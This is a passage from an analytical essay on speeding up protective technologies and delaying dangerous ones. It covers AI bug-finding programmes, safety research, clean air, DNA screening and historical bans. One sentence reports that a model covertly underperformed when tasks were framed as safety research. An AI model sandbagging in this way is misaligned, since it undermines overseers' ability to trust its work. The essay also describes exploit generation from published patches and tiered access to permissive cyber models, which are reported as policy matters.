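| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

When *r* is below one half, the attacker's number never falls, however good the search tools become, so the phase that favours defenders arrives only if they fix more than half of what they find in time. This calculation is very simplified, and the 12 per cent comes from one programme at one point in time, but the result suggests that money for repair may now do more good than money for better search. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a more elaborate model to show that faster repair alone isn't enough either. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence, and patching keeps up, but attacks still grow without limit because defenders don't discover flaws fast enough.

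A security fix can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes its fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to work backwards from those fixes to the flaws (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, 2026). The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. About $1,000 of computing was enough to build an attack that could read a user's files as soon as the user opened a web page. Firefox has released updates faster since September, which gives attackers less time to exploit published fixes but doesn't eliminate the delay.

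Others think the whole programme has achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attackers should rarely be able to use a flaw that defenders fixed first. The critique's count of duplicates, or findings that someone else had already made, is more useful. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, although part of the jump may reflect when Anthropic updated its records. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders have the advantage when both sides tend to find the same flaws. But if other searchers keep finding the flaws Anthropic found, attackers can probably find them too before they are patched.

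False alarms add to maintainers' work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that defenders will eventually gain a decisive advantage because they control their own networks and can monitor everything on them. Its main concern is organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. This fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well. A well-funded browser team can hope to get past the dangerous phase, while a volunteer project or a small hospital may stay in it for years.

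### Does AI safety research make AI safer?

A similar dispute concerns research that is meant to be protective from the start. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system by having people compare pairs of its outputs and pushing the system towards the kind they prefer. Some of the researchers saw this as a step towards AI that does what people want. The method also made language models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Later that year the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI.

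Some critics, including Nielsen, think that certain safety research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done more harm than good. AI companies often say that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this, but expects the same work to help others build capable systems that are not aligned.

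Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that an extremely powerful AI could do enormous damage even if it obeyed its user perfectly, since the user could be a doomsday cult. On this view, the danger comes from the power the technology confers, whoever controls it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method, defended it in 2023, arguing that developers would soon have found other ways to make models useful, so the research changed the pace of development less than critics suppose. He also thought that holding it back would have left an easy improvement for someone to make later, when models were more powerful, and that researchers needed simple methods before they could study harder failures. Sandberg gives a broader reason for the research. AI is so desirable that people are unlikely to give it up, and it could be disastrous if powerful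 systems arrive before anyone can make them safe.

Both sides can be right about different projects. A project's effect on the order of arrival depends on how far it brings forward the means of control compared with the danger. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive 24 months before a reliable way to control it, a project that brings control forward by 12 months and the AI by 3 shortens the gap to 15 months. If the project instead brings control forward by 3 months and the AI by 12, the gap grows to 33 months. Nobody has measured these effects for any real project, so the dispute rests largely on guesses about what other developers would have done.

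AI safety research passes a partial test for being protective if it improves something that doesn't improve on its own as models get more capable, such as resistance to flattering the user. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores, including those on a popular truthfulness benchmark, mostly tracked ability. Ordinary progress will raise such scores with little special safety work. Even research that passes the test can make products safer and so easier to sell, which makes some acceleration hard to avoid. The test also doesn't address Nielsen's worry about obedient AI in the wrong hands, which would require other protections.

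### Nielsen's advice

These ambiguities led Nielsen to ask whether differential technological development is a useful category. Existing technologies are often easy to judge. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that fire-resistant building materials reduce risk. But the strategy is supposed to guide investment in new technologies with effects far in the future, which are much harder to judge. Nielsen admits he is tempted by the alternative of dealing with problems only when they are imminent or well understood.

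He does not reach a firm conclusion, but he suggests that funders regularly reassess whether a line of work is still protective and get independent assessments from people with different backgrounds. He also suggests that prediction markets might help, and that historians could survey past technologies to find out which ones had surprising effects, good or bad. These are sensible ways to improve the judgements, but they do not specify what an assessor should look for. Sandberg is more optimistic because he thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good.

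### Four criteria

The first criterion is that the technology must act directly on the harm it is supposed to prevent. A seat belt holds the passenger in a crash, whereas a study of driver psychology reduces deaths only if a long chain of other people act on it. The second is that success must be measurable in a way that people with different values can accept. Sandberg adapted both from rules for technological fixes that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published in Nature in 2008, which ASU News described in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

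Two more criteria matter when the danger comes from an adversary. First, the protection should work without the attacker's cooperation. A filter that stops an AI model from helping with weapons fails this test if the attacker can switch to an unfiltered model, although it may still prevent accidents and casual misuse. Second, the technology should be of little use for attack, including the indirect use that worried critics of the missile shield. This is the most serious criterion to fail, because advancing the technology could then create the harm it was meant to prevent.

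**Far-ultraviolet light** does well on all four. Lamps that emit light at about 222 nanometres damage microbes in the air, but the light barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the airborne level by about 98 per cent. The light prevents harm directly, by destroying pathogens as they pass from one person to another. Researchers can count live microbes in the air, but showing that fewer people fall ill is harder because people also catch infections in rooms without lamps.

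Far-ultraviolet lamps work even if nobody knows which pathogen an attacker has chosen. They should even work against mirror bacteria, because mirror-image molecules absorb ordinary light just as normal ones do, but they would protect only people indoors, not crops or wild animals. A state with lamps in all its buildings might feel slightly safer using a biological weapon, which is a much weaker version of the missile-shield problem. The lamps also produce some ozone, so buildings need adequate ventilation. Far-ultraviolet light is a protective technology with side effects that engineers can measure and limit.

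**AI that finds software flaws** has a mixed result. It doesn't need the attacker's cooperation, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update. The obvious measure, the number of published flaws, is also poor. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that this number is not a reliable guide to security, since companies need not publish the flaws they find themselves. Mozilla also recently began listing certain flaws separately instead of in groups, which raises the count without making the browser any less safe. The time from a flaw's discovery until most users have the fix would be a better measure.

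The main drawback of AI hacking agents is that they can obviously be used for attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that researchers who build them usually say they want to prepare defenders, and often add that their prototypes are too weak for real misuse. The second reason stops being true as the underlying models improve. AI that finds security flaws is protective if defenders get it first and can fix what it finds, and dangerous otherwise. Tools that write and test patches are easier to endorse, though attackers can also learn from the patches.

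**Enhancing pathogens to study them** does worst. In 2011 two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said that health agencies could then watch for the same mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. This benefit reaches patients only after several further steps, and experts disagree about how large it is. A virus might become transmissible through mutations that nobody has studied, and an attacker could choose a different route, so the protection partly depends on researchers having anticipated the threat. The danger, however, comes directly from the work, because the experiment succeeds only if it makes the pathogen more dangerous.

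The work could still be worthwhile if it answered an urgent question that safer methods could not. But it fits poorly with a strategy of developing protection first. Sandberg suggests building weak points into the pathogens that researchers modify, and promoting vaccines that work against the whole class of pathogens under study. Such vaccines would help no matter which mutations appeared.

### Sorting applications instead

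In these cases, it was easier to judge an application than the whole technology behind it. A universal vaccine is protective and a more transmissible flu virus is dangerous, but neither label sensibly fits biotechnology as a whole. A funder who judges individual applications needs to know only what the project will do and who will have the result, and can ignore most of the uses that make the overall effect of a general-purpose technology impossible to add up.

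But a technology's protective and dangerous uses cannot always be separated. One advanced AI model can find a software flaw, write the patch and build the attack, and a company that improves the model for one of these purposes will probably improve it for the others. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". This is nearly right for advanced AI but too strong as a general claim, since a germ-killing lamp is not close to any weapon.

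Developers can still restrict who uses a dual-use model for a while. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that maintain important software, but not to the public. This made the model mostly protective for as long as others had nothing similar. The next month, the company said many developers would soon have equally capable models. By August, anyone could download GLM 5.3, which was capable enough to use Firefox's published fixes to attack Firefox users.

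## How can protective technologies be made to arrive sooner?

Governments and donors can speed up a technology by paying for the research behind it, by promising to reward or buy the result, or by making rules that require people to use it. A company with a powerful tool can let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Solar power has the longest record of deliberate acceleration, since governments supported it for decades while it was much too expensive to compete.

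### How solar power became cheap

Sandberg prefers solar power as an example of how to speed up a technology, rather than the usual crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Those two probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but national rivalry drove them and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and few protective technologies are likely to have that kind of political motivation or funding.

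Solar panels follow an experience curve, which means that their price falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. One can write it as

*P* = *P*₀ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

where *P*₀ is the starting price, *r* is the learning rate and *n* is the number of doublings. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives an average learning rate of about 20 per cent across several studies of solar panels. At that rate, ten doublings leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original price. The actual price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, over almost 21 doublings. That works out at about 24 per cent per doubling (the page's own figure of 19 per cent for the same data comes from an arithmetic slip).

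Since the price depends on cumulative output rather than the date, early buyers can make it fall sooner. Suppose a technology's cumulative output must double ten times before it can compete with its rivals, and each doubling takes three years without intervention, for a total of 30 years. If subsidised buyers bring about the first five doublings in five years instead of 15, the technology becomes competitive ten years sooner, even if later growth is no faster.

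The early doublings are also the cheapest, because so little exists to double. The world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels in 1976, so a buyer could have doubled that for about $32 million. The last doubling before 2019 cost more than $100 billion. Germany intervened between these extremes with a renewable energy law in 2000, which guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. This was far above the market price of electricity, so manufacturers could build factories knowing they would have customers.

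The curve alone doesn't prove that buying more panels made them cheaper, since cheaper panels also attract buyers. University College Cork's *Why has the cost of renewable energy fallen so much* describes the relationship as a correlation and attributes part of the fall to luck, scientific breakthroughs and erratic policy. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when demand for weapons depended on the fighting rather than on their price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that prices fell quickly as production surged, and more slowly once the war ended. This supports subsidising early demand, at least for mass-produced goods. But according to Our World in Data, most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow such a curve.

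Solar power also had a huge potential market, because anyone who buys a panel gets electricity. Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* reports that new renewable power is now cheaper than new fossil power in most places, so sales no longer depend on concern about the climate. An airport that installs a pathogen detector, however, mostly protects strangers. If a government stops paying for such detectors, lower prices may not attract enough other buyers to make up for the lost sales.

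### Paying for research or for results

A research grant lets work start sooner. Grants suit ideas that are too far from becoming products for any company to estimate their value. In 2013, DARPA awarded Moderna, which then had nothing to sell, up to $25 million to work on messenger RNA medicines against infectious disease. In 2020, Moderna designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Private investors had put in far more than DARPA by then, so it is hard to say how much time the grant saved.

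Sandberg notes that the first investigations of a new area often teach researchers the most, which makes neglected fields unusually sensitive to extra money. Other technologies need heavy investment before they visibly improve, so a small grant may achieve nothing. Grants are also politically easy, because new funding excites researchers, whereas restrictions create opponents. But academics may pursue new funding too readily and relabel what they were already doing.

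With a prize, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. DARPA's contest for AI that finds and repairs software flaws produced seven finalist systems in two years. DARPA paid the winning team $4 million in August 2025 and required the finalists to publish their code. Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million in 2014 for a quick test to show doctors whether a patient needed antibiotics, and nobody won it until 2024. DARPA's contestants could build on language models that other companies had trained at great expense, whereas a medical test needs years of development and trials with patients. A prize attracts effort but does little to shorten steps, such as patient trials, that are slow for other reasons.

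In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that meets a set standard, so manufacturers can build factories before they have ordinary customers. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers who joined agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund topped up the price of their early doses. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

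That comparison involves just one other vaccine, and companies had nearly finished developing the pneumococcal vaccines when the commitment began. The case is therefore better evidence about building factories sooner than about inventing things sooner. The same is partly true of Covid-19. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised their vaccine, and Americans received the first doses that December. Nobody could yet write as clear a contract for a reliable method of controlling advanced AI as for vaccine doses, because nobody knows what test such a method should have to pass.

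### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Replacing today's encryption is urgent even if powerful quantum computers are many years away, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

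*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay private for ten years, replacing their encryption takes eight years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years, then records created in the last three years before the replacement finishes will become readable too soon.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for new ciphers in 2016. It accepted 69 entries, and cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's designs. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a candidate that had reached a late round, in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after the competition opened. A hurried choice could have put the broken cipher into billions of devices.

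Official deadlines then created demand, so suppliers who invest early can count on having customers. US officials aim to move federal systems to the new ciphers by 2035, and estimated in 2024 that this would cost about $7.1 billion. The National Security Agency told suppliers that new equipment for national-security systems would have to support the ciphers from January 2027.

Web traffic has moved to quantum-resistant encryption fastest. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used it. A few companies control the main browsers and can update them automatically, so most users never had to make a decision. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and devices that nobody updates are further behind. The danger may also be getting closer. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google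 estimated that a machine with fewer than a million quantum bits could break a common form of encryption in under a week, down from the 20 million he estimated in 2019.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening takes staff time and delays honest customers, while the benefit goes to everyone, so a company that screens carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had shipped them.

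The United States tried to correct the incentive through its purchasing power. A 2024 framework required institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, just as the requirement was due to take effect, the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. With the rule in doubt, a supplier that had invested in screening to win federally funded customers lost much of its reason for doing so.

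Better software can arrive much faster. Sandberg argues that screening has to go beyond lists of known pathogens, and an experiment published in *Science* in October 2025 showed why. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and existing screening programs missed many of them. After the developers improved the programs, they caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. Several groups now offer free screening software, which lowers a supplier's costs but doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

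In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert expected that even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, compulsory screening and stronger AI safeguards together would cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. The forecast doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of the AI safeguards.

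### Detecting pathogens and cleaning the air

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal unexpected pathogens, whereas an ordinary laboratory test detects only the pathogen it was designed to find. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the biosecurity group SecureBio, applies metagenomic sequencing to wastewater and searches for sequences that look engineered or are becoming more common. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 1,000, gives about ten extra days to respond.

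Funding for pathogen detection tends to disappear between emergencies. The United States built a national wastewater monitoring network during the Covid-19 pandemic, but in 2025 the administration proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Few other buyers could replace this funding, and a detection system shut down for several years between emergencies may not be available for the next one.

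Clean-air technology has a better chance of following the path of solar power, because lamps and filters are factory products that could become cheaper as more are made, and almost every building could use them. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, published a standard for how much pathogen-free air a building should supply per person when infection risk is high. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing light all count, so owners can choose whichever is cheapest. But the standard is voluntary, and the owner pays for the equipment while the occupants get most of the benefit. Legislators could create a large market by writing the standard into building codes.

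### Funding AI safety research

In February 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called for proposals in technical AI safety and expected to spend $40 million on them within five months. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project that July with £15 million from government and private partners, offering researchers up to £1 million each along with computing power. In October, OpenAI's non-profit foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and what it called AI resilience, but didn't say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it.

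It is hard to tell what funding for AI safety achieves. The price per watt of solar power showed each year whether subsidies were working. AI safety has no comparable measure, and scores on many of its benchmarks improve anyway as models become more capable. A funder can count papers and trained researchers, but these counts don't show whether a reliable way to control AI will arrive sooner.

### Defensive acceleration

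Vitalik Buterin presented d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in the essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, and revised it in *d/acc: one year later* in January 2025. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants technologies that make people easier to defend without putting anybody in charge of defending them. These include sturdier physical infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true. One of his examples is Switzerland, where he thinks the mountains helped local self-government survive by favouring defenders.

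Bostrom's principle has no such political condition, and it includes delaying dangerous technologies. Bostrom could count a worldwide surveillance system that caught people making biological weapons as protective, and he turns to such measures where ordinary protection can't keep up. Buterin's programme aims to make such systems unnecessary, because whoever ran them could abuse them. Both approaches favour air filters and vaccines, but they disagree where the most effective protection needs central control.

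The 2025 revision brings Buterin's programme somewhat closer to Bostrom's principle. Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready if extremely powerful AI arrives within a few years. He first proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proves insufficient, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none. Bostrom's principle always allowed such delaying measures, and this one needs more central authority than the rest of Buterin's programme.

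### Giving defenders the model first

Early access is unusual among these instruments because it requires no new invention. The developer already has a tool that both attackers and defenders would want, and decides who gets it first. Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its partners. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

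In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join the project, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had to use their advantage quickly.

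Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. But by then Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet managed to report to the maintainers. It had offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations, although the problem was that too few people were available to check and fix flaws. The imbalance is a little less bad than it looks, because many partners also use the model to write patches, and Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

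In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is reasonable, because attackers would read them too. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the record. Until then, they must take the totals largely on trust. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three totals in November after discovering that many of its reports duplicated one another.

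OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to its models. The public gets GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards. Defenders who pass an identity check get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled. In the company's example, the public version refuses to write an attack for a known flaw, the second version writes one so that a defender can test a repair, and only the third will run it against a live system.

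OpenAI's three levels of access let it reach more defenders than Anthropic did at first, but they also let attackers use the underlying model, restrained by refusals and monitoring. A wide release protects better than a restricted one if those safeguards are strong, but not if they are weak. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic had also adopted three levels of access, which included later, more capable models.

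Both arrangements risk leaving out organisations with no security team to apply for access. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would let approved security companies build its model into their products. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists partners such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and also lets specialist firms operate the tools for customers. A hospital could then benefit through a supplier it already pays. OpenAI's announcements include many partner endorsements but no count of flaws fixed, so the two companies' results can't be compared.

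### Removing hacking material from a model's training

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who gets access, so any protection has to be part of the model. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming. This filtering is a safety technology because it changes the risky model itself.

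The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without filtering. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still outperformed its predecessor, so an attacker who switched from the older model would gain some ability.

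The effect was probably modest because breaking into software depends so much on understanding software. Filtering may work better for specialised facts. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without text on dangerous biology still largely lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to add it. Moonshot's two scores don't show how easily somebody could restore the missing hacking skill. The filtering presumably also makes the model worse at helping people check their own software, and Moonshot gives such help as a reason for publishing open models.

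### Using AI for protective research

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up particular uses of AI that would help against existential risks. These include forecasting, checking compliance with treaties, detecting pathogens and automating AI safety research. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* describes the idea as a form of defensive acceleration specific to AI.

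Forethought doubts that anyone could bring a major application forward by decades, because companies will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible. It thinks speeding one up by months is realistic, and sometimes by years if the application is less profitable or harder to imagine. When AI is improving rapidly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous capability it is meant to counter.

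One way to gain those months is to collect training data and design tests for a useful task in advance, so that models can learn it as soon as they are able. Another is to build software around existing models to improve their performance on the task. Forethought also suggests removing obstacles unrelated to AI, such as awkward interfaces or institutions that aren't ready to use a new tool. Most of this work can be done without anyone else's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires wide agreement.

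Forethought's remaining suggestion is to persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. This may be its most valuable suggestion if AI comes to do most research, but the best-known promise of this kind went badly. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said that the team had been struggling for computing power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that donors could avoid depending on such promises by buying early access to the best models and paying for the research themselves. It also warns that privacy concerns and procurement rules may make governments slow to use AI advice.

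AI that speeds up all computer-based work equally could also make dangerous technologies arrive before protective ones. Suppose a vaccine needs 12 months of work on computers and 24 months of trials, while a dangerous program needs 40 months of work on computers and no trials. The vaccine arrives first, after 36 months. If AI makes all the computer work ten times faster, the vaccine still takes about 25 months, but the dangerous program takes four. Protective projects with slow physical steps therefore need a head start, or funding to shorten those steps, for example by preparing factories and trial sites in advance.

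The quality of the work is also uncertain. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that a model performed worse on a task when testers framed it as safety research.

### When acceleration fails

Research money can be wasted if too few people buy the result. With government support, the American company Achaogen developed an antibiotic against resistant bacteria, which regulators approved in June 2018. Doctors sensibly keep such drugs in reserve, so sales were small, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. To address this problem, England's health service now pays manufacturers of certain antibiotics a fixed yearly fee, regardless of how much its doctors use the drugs. Similar fees could work for other protections that people hope never to need, such as spare vaccine factories.

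Adoption can lag even when a product is cheap and already in place. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but only about 14 per cent of people wore them in 1983. States then began requiring people to wear them, and use reached about half by 1990. Inventing the seat belt sooner would have saved few of the people who died unbelted during those years. A funder who looks only at when a technology first works could easily fund invention when slow adoption is the main obstacle.

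Funding is least reliable at speeding up protective technologies that need wholly new science. Sandberg, following Sarewitz and Nelson, expects research to help most when it improves an existing standard technique. Entirely new tools may take too long, fail, or turn out too specialised to spread. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Decades of well-funded research have not produced a licensed one. Vaccines against Covid-19 took less than a year, largely because researchers had already studied related viruses and knew which protein to target.

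Nobody knows which of these cases the control of advanced AI will resemble. If improving present training methods is enough, more money and computing power should speed up progress fairly predictably. If control requires a new idea, funders can support more people to look for one, but they can't count on anyone finding it before AI becomes dangerous.

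## How can a dangerous technology be delayed or stopped, and when has it worked?

When protection can't be developed faster, the other way to gain time is to delay the dangerous technology. Governments have rarely stopped a technology permanently, but they have sometimes delayed one by several years.

### Where a technology can be held back

A funder can hold back research by not paying for it. This needs no inspectors, but it affects only researchers who depend on that funder. Since 1996, the Dickey-Wicker amendment has barred US federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. As Sandberg recounts, privately funded work continued, and states offered their own money so that laboratories would not move abroad. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

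Withholding a result from publication can slow other laboratories while few people know it, although someone else may discover it too. Governments can also enforce secrecy, as in the US, where the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Sandberg cites research finding that such orders kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work on them, even after officials lifted the orders.

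Controls on materials have worked best for nuclear weapons. Governments could not keep the general principles of the bomb secret, but they could restrict the raw materials and key components, which are hard to make. Controls on equipment work similarly, except that a machine keeps running after its supplier stops selling. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell them to China. Chinese factories still make fairly advanced chips with older ASML machines.

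A ban on testing leaves developers unsure whether a new design works. Large underground nuclear tests are easy to detect because seismometers pick them up from thousands of kilometres away. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 but kept its existing weapons in service with the help of computer simulations, so a test ban restrains new designs more than proven ones. Banning AI tests could backfire, since developers also use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous.

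Restrictions on deployment can wait until people know more about a technology's effects, but by then the capability exists, and somebody may steal it or break the rules. These restrictions work better when users depend on an intermediary that obeys the law. In 2006 the US Congress stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to illegal gambling sites, and Sandberg credits this with preventing the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans. The delay lasted roughly a decade, and the market has grown enormously since the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018.

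### When bans hold

Sandberg finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

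Bans also restrain research and commercial sales more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies usually obey the law. Recreational drugs remain widely available after decades of prohibition, and criminals keep inventing new ones, but scientific research on the banned drugs fell drastically. A ban on a dangerous technology could likewise stop research on defenses against it without stopping attackers.

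The writer Kevin Kelly, more pessimistic, argues in *The Futility of Prohibition* that a technology banned in one place thrives in another, and that bans are becoming shorter as technology speeds up. But the list of bans he uses includes only those that have ended. A ban from 1600 could be on the list after lasting 300 years, while a ban from 1990 could be on it only if it ended within a few decades, so recent bans would look shorter even if bans were lasting as long as ever.

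A different weakness of Sandberg's pattern is that he derived it from the same cases it is meant to explain. A lasting ban also doesn't by itself show that demand was low, so a fairer test looks for separate evidence of demand, such as paying customers, military programmes or people willing to break the rules.

### Secrecy about nuclear fission

In February 1939, weeks after German chemists reported evidence that uranium nuclei could split, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists keep quiet about any neutrons the splitting released. Those neutrons could split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway in March, and he declined a second appeal. In April the group estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Two groups of German physicists alerted their government that month, and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia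 University published their results.

The attempt caused no meaningful delay. Any laboratory with uranium and a source of neutrons could repeat the experiment, and nobody had authority over the laboratories in both New York and Paris.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Physicists at Columbia found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging they did not publish. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded American journals to hold back papers on uranium. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less pure graphite and concluded in 1941 that graphite would not work, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. He might have found his mistake if the Columbia result had been published. Historians disagree about how much the mistake slowed the programme, which also lacked money and priority, so nobody knows how much delay the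 secrecy caused.

Stopping publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

More centralised decision-making explains the partial success of 1940 better than low demand does, since several governments were becoming interested in nuclear weapons. War gave physicists a reason to accept a common rule, and one committee could reach the editors of the main American journals.

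### Blinding lasers and human cloning

Governments adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Sandberg, praised the governments for acting "before a stream of victims gave visible proof of its tragic effects".

There was some demand for these weapons. A Chinese company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes at a distance, and the US Army was developing one until it cancelled the project in 1995. But armies already had many other ways to disable a soldier. The protocol also let them keep lasers that measure distance, disable sensors or temporarily dazzle people, which Sandberg thinks may partly circumvent the ban.

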